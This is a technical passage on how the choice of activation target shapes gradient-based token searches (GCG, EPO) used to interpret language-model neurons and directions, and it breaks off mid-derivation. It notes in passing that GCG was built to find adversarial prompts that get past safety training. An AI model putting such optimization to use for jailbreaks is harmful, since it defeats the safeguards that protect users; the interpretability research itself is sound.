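# How the choice of activation target shapes token search in language models

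## How a token search against an internal activation works

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. A token search is an algorithm that changes a prompt's tokens step by step to improve a score computed from those activations. Researchers use it mostly to learn what some part of a model responds to. They pick the part, run the search, and read the resulting prompt. The idea comes from work on image models, where people adjust a picture until one unit of the network responds as strongly as possible, a technique called "feature visualization" or "dreaming". *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapted the technique to text. This is difficult because a prompt consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can.

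The usual alternative is to run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages that most strongly activate the chosen part of the model. One scan covers thousands of parts at once, while each part needs its own search, so scanning takes less compute for a survey of many parts but more for a handful. A search can also find text that appears in no corpus. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) adds that corpus examples cannot easily separate two features that happen to occur together, such as a subject and the language people use to write about it.

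The activation target defines what a token search scores. It specifies a place in the model, a quantity computed there, and the value sought. Two targets that a researcher intends as versions of the same feature can lead to quite different text. Understanding why requires knowing what can be read inside a model and how the search uses it.

### What there is to read inside a model

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model begins by looking up each token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Pythia-12B, the open model that Thompson and colleagues studied, $d$ is 5,120.

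These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, each of which adds its output to the vector at every token position:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the vector at one position, $F$ is the block, and Norm is a rescaling step. Each block only adds to $h$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 260 hidden states, and a search could target any of them.

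In these models, attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Swapping the seventh token therefore doesn't change the hidden states at positions one to six, and the hidden state at position one depends only on the first token. Editing the eighth token can't help a search that targets the hidden state at position seven.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In its older form it multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

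$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\mathrm{in}})\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for a coordinate of the inner vector after the nonlinearity. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate by itself, these coordinates are more likely to mean something individually than the coordinates of a hidden state are. Most current models have a gated version, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

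$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The natural counterpart of a neuron in such a model is one coordinate of that product.

The Norm step comes in two versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

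$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \qquad\quad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants learned in training. Multiplying $h$ by ten does not change the output of either formula. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the next block therefore depends far more on the direction of a hidden state than on its scale. The residual stream still carries the original scale, so a score taken before normalization can rank prompts differently from one taken after it.

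### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most searches against activations build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 to find adversarial prompts, text that gets a model to produce output its safety training should prevent. The same procedure can use any score that has a derivative with respect to the input. GCG's main ingredients come from earlier work. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar loop to find prompts that bring out a model's knowledge of facts and sentiment.

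GCG starts from a prompt of fixed length, often random tokens, and computes the score $S$. It then needs to know which swaps might raise $S$. Looking up a row in a table has no derivative, so GCG writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at the token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the same row as the lookup, and multiplication does have a derivative. One backward pass through the model now yields a number for every position $j$ and every vocabulary token $v$:

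$$g_{j,v} = E_v \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of $v$ and $x_j$ is the embedding now at position $j$. If token $u$ stands there at present, replacing it by $v$ should change the score by roughly $(E_v - E_u)\cdot \partial S/\partial x_j$. The part with $E_u$ is the same for every replacement, so ranking tokens by $g_{j,v}$ is enough.

For each position, GCG keeps a list of the $k$ tokens with the best values. It then draws a batch of candidate prompts, each made by replacing the token at one random position in the current prompt with a random token from that position's list. An ordinary forward pass gives each candidate's true score. The best candidate becomes the new prompt, even if it scores worse than the current one, and the loop repeats.

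With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 12-token prompt, there are about 600,000 possible single-token swaps. The gradient from one backward pass gives an estimate for all of them, and forward passes then check a few dozen. Settings vary with the task. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG as a baseline, they used ten-token prompts, lists of 512 tokens, 32 candidates per step and 50 steps, with six prompts running in parallel. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) had only one token to replace, so they could test all 256 tokens on their list.

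### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A prompt that GCG has optimized for an activation alone usually looks like gibberish, a run of word fragments, punctuation and several scripts at once. Thompson and colleagues wanted prompts that a person could read, and extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO. Its score subtracts a fluency penalty from the feature $f$ under study:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

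The prompt $t$ has $n$ tokens, and $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction for the next token after the first $i$. The cross-entropy $H$ is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The second term is $\lambda$ times the average cross-entropy over the prompt. This average has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large text corpus, and Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

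No single $\lambda$ suits every feature, so EPO keeps a population of prompts, each selected under a different value. The published runs used eight values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. At each step, every prompt produces 32 variants by GCG's method, and EPO keeps the best of all 256 variants under each $\lambda$. The same variant may be kept for several values, and forbidding this made the results substantially worse. The final prompts range from fluent text with a modest activation to nonsense with a high one. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

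Both algorithms often get stuck at prompts that no single swap improves. To escape, EPO restarts every 30 steps. It draws a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that scores best under that $\lambda$. The population is much worse right after a restart, but within ten steps it is typically better than before at every level of fluency. A full run of 300 steps tests 76,800 candidates and took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

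Because EPO's score is a sum, its result also depends on the units of the target. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for features on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need rescaling. If $f$ runs into the hundreds, a penalty weight of 10 has little effect. Plain GCG avoids this problem because doubling the score changes neither the order of the tokens in each list, since all the gradients double too, nor the order of the tested candidates.

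### The four choices in a target

An activation target specifies a layer, a token position, a quantity to read there, and a score that turns this quantity into a single number. The quantity can be a neuron's activation, the whole hidden state, the hidden state's projection onto a direction (its dot product with a fixed vector), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites hidden states as sparse sums of learned directions.

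The four are easy to confuse because a phrase like "maximize this feature" specifies only the quantity. Cardoso and colleagues maximized one SAE latent at the last position of the prompt. Kolling and colleagues needed pairs of tokens with a prescribed similarity for experiments on how models learn associations. They fixed the first token and searched for a second, scoring each candidate by how far the cosine similarity of the two hidden states was from the middle of the desired range. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, kept GCG's search and changed only the score. The goal was a suffix with the same internal effect as a steering vector, which is a vector added to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. In one case, the intended change was to make the model answer in German. The search compared hidden states at four layers at once, on the fixed tokens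 between the user's text and the model's reply.

| Work | Layer | Position | Quantity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | one of six in Gemma 2 2B | last token | one SAE latent | its activation, to maximize |
| Kolling and colleagues | last | both tokens of a pair | cosine similarity of the two hidden states | squared distance from the middle of a range |
| Akar | four, for example 10, 14, 18 and 22 in Gemma 2 2B | fixed tokens after the suffix | whole hidden states | squared error, summed over layers and positions |

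### Where the target enters the search

GCG uses the target at two points in each step, and uses it differently at each. Let $h$ be the hidden state that the search reads. By the chain rule the estimate for token $v$ at position $j$ becomes

$$g_{j,v} = E_v^{\top} J_j^{\top}\, \nabla_h S, \qquad J_j = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}$$

The Jacobian $J_j$ is a matrix that gives how each coordinate of $h$ responds to a small change in each coordinate of the embedding at position $j$. It depends on the model and the current prompt, while $E_v$ depends only on the model. Once the layer and position are fixed, only $\nabla_h S$ depends on the choice of quantity and score. If the score is the projection onto a direction $w$, $S = w\cdot h$, the gradient is $w$ at every step. If the score is the negative squared error to a goal $h^*$, $S = -\lVert h-h^*\rVert^2$, the gradient is $2(h^*-h)$, which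 changes with every swap and is largest in the coordinates where $h$ is farthest from $h^*$.

The search uses the gradient of $S$ to choose which tokens get onto the lists, then, after the forward passes, uses only the value of $S$ to pick the winner. A score can work well for one of these steps and badly for the other. For example, if a score stays at zero until the prompt contains the right word, its value would identify a good candidate, but its gradient would be zero until then, so the lists would be arbitrary and the search would be guessing.

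The proposals and the final choice can use different formulas. Thompson and colleagues included EPO's fluency penalty in both. They note that AutoDAN, a search from the adversarial literature, computes fluency separately from the gradient when it selects tokens. They thought this was probably more reliable, but did not want another setting to tune.

### Maximizing and matching

A search can maximize a quantity or try to match a particular value. When it maximizes, nobody knows the highest attainable value. One must exist, since there are finitely many prompts of a given length, but with 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $2\times10^{56}$ prompts, too many to check. Researchers therefore compare the result with an outside reference. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation ratio, which is the activation of the found prompt divided by the highest activation found in a text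 corpus. A ratio above one means that the search found a higher activation than the corpus did, but it doesn't show how much higher the activation could go. Many unrelated prompts may also reach the same activation, since one number constrains a text very little.

Matching has a known optimum, which is zero for squared error and one for cosine similarity. If the goal $h^*$ came from running the model on real text, at least one prompt, the original, reaches it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this to rebuild a text token by token. This is possible because causal attention makes the hidden state at each position depend only on the tokens so far. At each position, the method first adjusts a vector that need not correspond to any token until the mean squared error is small. Then it picks a real token and measures the error again. *Language Models are Injective and Hence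 Invertible* (2025) also adjusts such a vector, using gradients, but it tries real tokens along the way, starting with those whose embeddings are nearest, and checks each against the known hidden state.

When the researcher constructs the target activations, there is no longer a guarantee that some prompt can produce them. Akar adds a vector to the model's hidden states, so the resulting target doesn't come from an existing text. Zero is still the lowest conceivable error, but possibly no prompt reaches it. If some error remains, the search may have failed or there may have been no exact match to find, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

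### How good a guide the gradient is

The search relies on the gradient to pick out promising tokens, but the gradient may be unreliable here because it describes the effect of very small changes, while a swap jumps from one embedding to another. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models misbehave, treats the accuracy of the gradient approximation as the core problem, so it restricts its search to a small neighbourhood of tokens.

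Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate directly on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they replayed the sequences of prompts from the most and least successful of their earlier GCG runs. Along the way, they generated 64 new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and another 64 by sampling tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point. They recorded which candidates improved on the prompt and where they ranked by gradient.

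Within the top 1,024 tokens, gradient rank hardly predicted whether a swap would help, but the best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Across the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with good gradients, so gradients are informative but coarse. Among candidates to which the model assigned high probability, many of the helpful ones had middling gradients. Some ranked at the very bottom, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which GCG would almost never try.

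The test covers one model and one kind of quantity, so its figures may not carry over to a squared error on whole hidden states, which has a quite different gradient. But it suggests that long candidate lists and many forward passes are worth the extra compute, because the forward passes have to correct the gradient's ranking of candidates.

A noisy guide also makes the result depend on luck. Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from the last three layers, weighted towards ones that had been hard for GCG, and started three runs for each from the same fluent prompt and three from the same string of random tokens. The fluent start did better in 62 percent of comparisons. Runs from an identical start still gave different results, with a median gap between the best and the worst of 0.20 times the highest corpus activation. If two targets are each tried only once, a difference of that size between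 them could come from the search alone.

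## Maximizing a single neuron

The simplest activation target is a neuron, one coordinate of a feed-forward block's inner vector. The model already computes this value, so a search can use it as a score without any extra training. The resulting text depends on whether the value is taken before or after the nonlinearity, and on how high a value the search reaches.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

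Let $x$ be the vector that enters the feed-forward block and $w$ the neuron's column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$. The block computes $z = w\cdot x$, plus a constant in some models, and then applies the nonlinear function $g$. A search can maximize either number:

$$S_{\mathrm{before}} = z,\quad \nabla_x S_{\mathrm{before}} = w \qquad\qquad S_{\mathrm{after}} = g(z),\quad \nabla_x S_{\mathrm{after}} = g'(z)\,w$$

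The second gradient is the first multiplied by a single number, the slope of $g$ at $z$. When that slope is positive, both scores rank the vocabulary identically, so GCG builds the same candidate lists from either.

The two scores differ when $z$ is low, which is common at the start of a search. Pythia-12B uses a nonlinearity called GELU, which is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a dip to about −0.17 at $z \approx -0.75$. Below that point its slope is slightly negative, so the gradient of $S_{\mathrm{after}}$ favours tokens that lower $z$ even further. Where the slope of $g$ is tiny, EPO's fluency penalty determines the lists almost alone. Scoring $z$ avoids both problems. Once the activation reaches 5, the two scores agree to five decimal places, so the choice affects the start of a search much more than the peak it reports.

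A gated neuron has two inputs, $p = w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$ and $q = w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x$, and its activation is $a = \mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,q$. The gradient mixes two vectors in proportions that change with the prompt:

$$\nabla_x a = \mathrm{SiLU}'(p)\,q\,w_{\mathrm{gate}} + \mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,w_{\mathrm{up}}$$

When $p$ is near zero, the second term vanishes and the first is about $\tfrac{q}{2}\,w_{\mathrm{gate}}$. The search then pushes $p$ up if $q$ is positive and down if $q$ is negative, because two negative factors also give a positive product. The same search can therefore go in opposite directions from two random starting prompts.

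### A ceiling on the activation

A nonlinearity with an upper limit causes problems when a search pushes a neuron close to that limit. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, searched for five-word inputs to Imaginet, a small model trained on image captions. Imaginet contains two recurrent networks, one that predicts the next word and one that predicts visual features of the scene. Their hidden units use tanh, which keeps each value between −1 and 1, and a search could easily push a single unit to its limit.

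Near tanh's limit of 1, the score barely distinguishes one input from another. At $z = 3$, tanh is 0.995 and its slope is 0.01, so raising $z$ to 5 adds only 0.005 to the score. Many different texts nearly tie for the maximum, and which one the search returns depends partly on chance. Poerner and colleagues therefore scored the mean activation of groups of units that tend to be active together. For the language model's output units, they maximized the linear score before the final nonlinearity.

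Their search also predates GCG. It represents each word as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adds random noise, and gradually sharpens the distribution until one word has nearly all the probability. The search reached significantly higher activations than a scan of the training captions, for both output units and groups of hidden units. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best passage in the captions was "finish line at a horse", which scored 9.45, while the search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which scored 13.32. The misspelling "motocycles" comes from the model's dictionary. The search result adds motorbikes, whereas the captions suggested that only horse racing mattered.

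GELU and SiLU have no upper limit, so neurons in current language models don't saturate at high activations. A search can keep finding text that activates a neuron more strongly, but it is unclear what we can learn about the neuron from that text.

### Searching for neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues published the first experiments on this kind of target in January 2024. They ran EPO on neurons of Pythia-12B with random 12-token prompts and 300 iterations per run. To avoid cherry-picking, they first ran it once on each of six neurons in different layers and reported the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so this cutoff corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 4.6.

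Requiring fluent text lowers the highest activation found much more for some neurons than for others. Neuron 0 in layer 2 (L2.N0) reached 2.59 under the cutoff, but 6.71 in a prompt with a perplexity above 150,000. L17.N3 reached 3.03 with "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", and only 3.62 without the fluency requirement. The researchers also replaced the token at each position in the prompts they found to see which positions affected the activation. The layer 2 neuron depended mostly on tokens near the end, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier context.

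L10.N5 was studied more closely in 60 runs, each starting from a different random prompt. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 were counted. The neuron activates strongly on phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also activates on misspellings such as "exmaple", which a researcher would have to search a lot of text to find.

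Some of the strongest prompts combine several such phrases, as in "ie for example". People rarely write this, but it can raise the score because the neuron's input is a sum. If separate parts of the model detect "i.e." and "example", their contributions can add up. Thompson and colleagues suspect that something similar explains "example f.ie.", which also scored highly. Prompts like these can reveal which inputs the neuron combines, but they would be misleading as examples of what typically activates it.

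| Text found for L10.N5 | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

For comparison, the researchers collected the 64 highest-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus examples, and less fluent prompts activated the neuron much more strongly. The 60 runs tested candidates totalling about 55 million tokens, a ninth of the number scanned in the Pile.

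### Neurons with several meanings

Thompson and colleagues report that many kinds of prompt produce activations up to 5 in L10.N5, but that nearly all prompts above 5 contain something related to examples. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The text that a run finds for such a neuron depends on the activation it reaches. The worst of the 60 runs stalled at 2.4, within the range that many kinds of prompt produce, and a researcher who had done only that run could easily have missed what the neuron mainly responds to at full strength.

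Higher activations don't always make a neuron easier to interpret. L3.N1000 responds to component-related words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list items such as "1:", and to the word "depending". The search found prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum of 4.6, but these features remained mixed even in the prompts with the highest activations, and the researchers still couldn't say what the neuron does.

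A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences can also mislead, because it may hold only in the collection of text that was searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated units of BERT, an older language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a convincing explanation. Across four collections, the units had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

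Annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, and in 27 of 33 sets for random directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore often come from one cluster and look alike, whether or not the direction represents a concept. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the final hidden state, so the finding applies less directly to neurons inside a feed-forward block.

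A token search doesn't depend on a corpus in the same way, but a random start and a fluency penalty can also confine it to one region of possible text. Trying several starts is the nearest equivalent to trying several datasets. EPO's runs end in quite different places, which gives some variety. Thompson and colleagues also point to methods from image models that reward variety directly, and to the common practice of reading examples from several levels of activation as well as the maximum. A search could do the same by targeting an activation of 3, for example, and then one of 6.

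### The 2026 case for neurons

Many researchers came to prefer SAE latents to neurons because neurons can be polysemantic. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find text to activate a chosen latent, describes latents as a more precise target. Several studies from 2026 challenge that preference. In one of them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

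The boldest version is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixture to neurons that came to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

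If this is right, a search that stops short of the maximum should usually return related text. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. Text that activated this neuron weakly would be a vague but useful clue to its subject. L10.N5 fits the account at high activations but less well below 5, where the text seemed unrelated to the examples. Closer study might have shown that some of that text was related.

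*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to search for extreme activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92 percent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A neuron's weaker, mixed activations may therefore matter little to what the model does. The study also describes an alternative to token search. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a model used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

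In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever text activated it. By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

The output can also explain odd search results. The best fluent prompt for L12.N2 in Pythia-12B was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un". The obvious continuation is "scathed". Perhaps the neuron helps to complete the word "unscathed", in which case the most informative token is missing from the prompt.

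The 2026 findings have critics. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts limit how much of a model's behaviour a search on one neuron can explain, though they don't show what each neuron means. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that how interpretable neurons look also depends on which prompts researchers run. This matters especially for token search, which deliberately looks beyond ordinary text, because a neuron with one function in a corpus may have others in the strange prompts that a search produces.

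### Separate searches for each sign

If a neuron's positive and negative activations have different functions, maximizing $a$ can reveal only the positive one, and finding the other requires a second search that maximizes $-a$. The second search would achieve little in Pythia-12B, because GELU's output never goes below −0.17, but gated neurons can have large activations of either sign.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this when its activation is negative, so maximizing $a$ would steer the search away from both. Maximizing $-a$ might find text about password cracking in one run and about the Bible in another, and the neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who didn't check its output.

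Even two searches can miss something, because each sign of $a$ can arise in two ways. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". They sorted its activations by the signs of the two inputs:

| Gate $p$ | Other input $q$ | Activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no obvious pattern |
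| positive | negative | negative | next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| negative | negative | positive | "again" is often the correct or a plausible next word |
| negative | positive | negative | no obvious pattern |

The case related to "again" makes up 17 percent of the neuron's activations, but a search that maximizes $a$ would probably miss it. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so with a negative gate the activation can't exceed 0.28 times the size of $q$. A positive gate has no such limit, so the search would tend to favor candidates in that range, where the researchers saw no pattern. To find the "again" case, it would have to reject every candidate with a positive $p$ or $q$ and maximize $a$ among the rest.

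## Maximizing the projection onto a direction

A neuron's value before the nonlinearity, $z = w\cdot x$, is already a projection onto a vector that the model learned. A search can do the same with any vector $w$ and any hidden state $h$:

$$S = w\cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i \qquad\quad \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_i} = w_i \qquad\quad \nabla_h S = w$$

The gradient of the projection with respect to the hidden state is always $w$, so it can't shrink to zero as a neuron's gradient can. GCG's candidate lists still change from step to step because the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the input tokens depends on the prompt.

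### Alignment and length

A dot product can rise in two ways, which are easier to see when it is written with lengths and an angle:

$$w\cdot h = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

Since $\lVert w\rVert$ is fixed, the search can increase the projection either by turning $h$ towards $w$ or by making $h$ longer. Suppose $w$ has length 1. A prompt whose hidden state has length 100 and a cosine of 0.3 with $w$ scores 30. If another prompt's hidden state has length 400 and a cosine of 0.1, it scores 40, so the search selects it even though its hidden state is much less aligned with $w$. The next block takes a normalized state as input, so the first prompt would give it a larger component along $w$.

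The gradient has a part along $h$, of size $\lVert w\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$, which changes the length of $h$, and a part at right angles to $h$, of size $\lVert w\rVert\sin\theta$, which changes its angle. In Pythia-12B's 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with a given hidden state, so at first nearly all of the gradient goes into turning the state toward the target direction. But this applies to tiny steps, and a token swap changes the state in one large step. A swap that makes the state four times as long without turning it multiplies a positive score by four.

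Researchers often subtract a mean hidden state $\mu$, averaged over many texts, before they project. If $\mu$ is fixed, this changes less than one might expect:

$$w\cdot(h-\mu) = w\cdot h - w\cdot\mu$$

The last term is the same for every prompt, so it shifts every score equally and leaves the gradient, the ranking of candidates and the winning prompt unchanged. It does change the ratios between scores. If $w\cdot\mu$ is 100, two prompts that score 110 and 105 before the subtraction score 10 and 5 after it. The subtraction also changes the cosine, because it removes the component that all hidden states share.

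### Where directions come from

A random vector is the simplest choice. It has no intended meaning, so it can test how far a search can push the hidden state, but not whether the resulting text explains anything. Even readable text wouldn't show that it does, since annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study found patterns in the top sentences for most random directions.

To get a direction for a particular concept, researchers often take a difference of means. They run the model on texts with and without the concept, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

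$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this formula to study a model's decision to call an external tool. The two groups are cases in which the model did and did not make the call, and the hidden states come from the position just before it writes any reasoning. For a direction that means "answer in German", Akar paired German questions and answers with their English counterparts. Without this pairing, the direction could also have reflected differences in subject matter, because a difference of means picks up anything that differs between the groups.

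A little algebra shows what a search on such a direction looks for. With $m$ as the midpoint between the two means,

$$\lVert h-\mu_-\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_+\rVert^2 = 2\,v\cdot(h-m)$$

Maximizing the projection therefore means finding a state $h$ whose squared distance from the average English text exceeds its squared distance from the average German text by as much as possible. This difference can keep growing as $h$ moves far away from both averages, so the best-scoring prompt may be quite unlike either group.

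A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. It computes $w\cdot h + b$ and converts the result into a probability that the concept is present. Its weight vector $w$ can serve as the direction. A search should use $w\cdot h$ rather than the probability, because the probability levels off near 1, as tanh does.

The model's output layer supplies another kind of direction, a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model normalizes the last hidden state and takes its dot product with each of these vectors. The results are called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Guda's *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* finds that the geometry of the residual stream is organized partly around the predicted token's vector.

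### Random directions in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested how well EPO can push the residual stream in arbitrary directions. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28) and used three methods to find prompts with a high projection onto each vector: sampling 1,024 prompts of random tokens, scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile, and running EPO.

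Some directions were much easier to reach than others, so raw scores would have been hard to compare. The researchers therefore converted each score $a$ into a z-value, using the mean and standard deviation of the 1,024 random prompts for the same direction and layer:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu_{\mathrm{random}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

A z-value of 5 means the prompt scored five standard deviations above the average random prompt. Converting scores to z-values removes the effect of the random vector's length and of any constant offset, but not the effect of differences in length between the hidden states of different prompts.

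With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest z-values and the random prompts did much worse. When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan was slightly ahead, though the two distributions were broadly similar. Most of EPO's advantage thus came from text that people would rarely write. When the researchers accepted scores up to three standard deviations below the best for a direction, the most fluent prompts had a cross-entropy distribution much like that of the Pile.

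The comparison also depends on how many directions someone wants to study. With EPO's standard settings, one run tests candidates totaling about 0.9 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what the scan processed. But the scan covered all 350 directions at once, while 350 separate runs would process about 320 million tokens and take around 19 hours on one graphics card. The scan is therefore the better choice for finding ordinary text for many directions.

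Random sampling can't substitute for either. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching 7.5 standard deviations by chance would take about a trillion draws from a normal distribution. The correct figure is closer to 30 trillion. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far out, but the conclusion still holds.

EPO's z-values were substantially lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Thompson and colleagues don't explain why. Middle-layer hidden states may be harder to control through the prompt, or they may vary more across random prompts, which would make $\sigma_{\mathrm{random}}$ larger and shrink every z-value.

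It is also unclear exactly what EPO maximized. The paper gives the score as

$$\left(\frac{x_L(t)-\mu_{x_L}}{\sigma_{x_L}}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

where $x_L(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $L$ for prompt $t$ and $v$ is the random vector, but it never states what the mean and deviation are taken over. They could be computed across the 5,120 coordinates of each hidden state, as in LayerNorm. The division would then remove the length of the centred state, and the score could rise only through better alignment. Or they could be fixed statistics for each coordinate, computed over many prompts. In that case the score is an ordinary projection onto a vector with coordinates $v_i/\sigma_i$, and a longer state can still raise it.

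The paper's phrase "normalized residual stream" suggests the LayerNorm version, but its notation suggests fixed statistics, because $x_L$ depends on the prompt $t$ while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ apparently don't. The experiment shows that a search can push a projection far beyond its usual range at every layer tested, but we can't tell how much of this came from changing the hidden state's direction and how much from increasing its length.

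### Logit differences as targets

A logit on its own is a poor target, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's prediction unchanged. Thompson and colleagues instead maximized the gap between the logit of a chosen token $g$ and that of its strongest competitor $k$. With $u_g$ and $u_k$ as the two tokens' output vectors and $\bar h$ as the normalized last hidden state, and leaving aside any constant offsets,

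$$S = u_g\cdot\bar h - \max_{i\ne g}\,u_i\cdot\bar h = (u_g-u_k)\cdot\bar h$$

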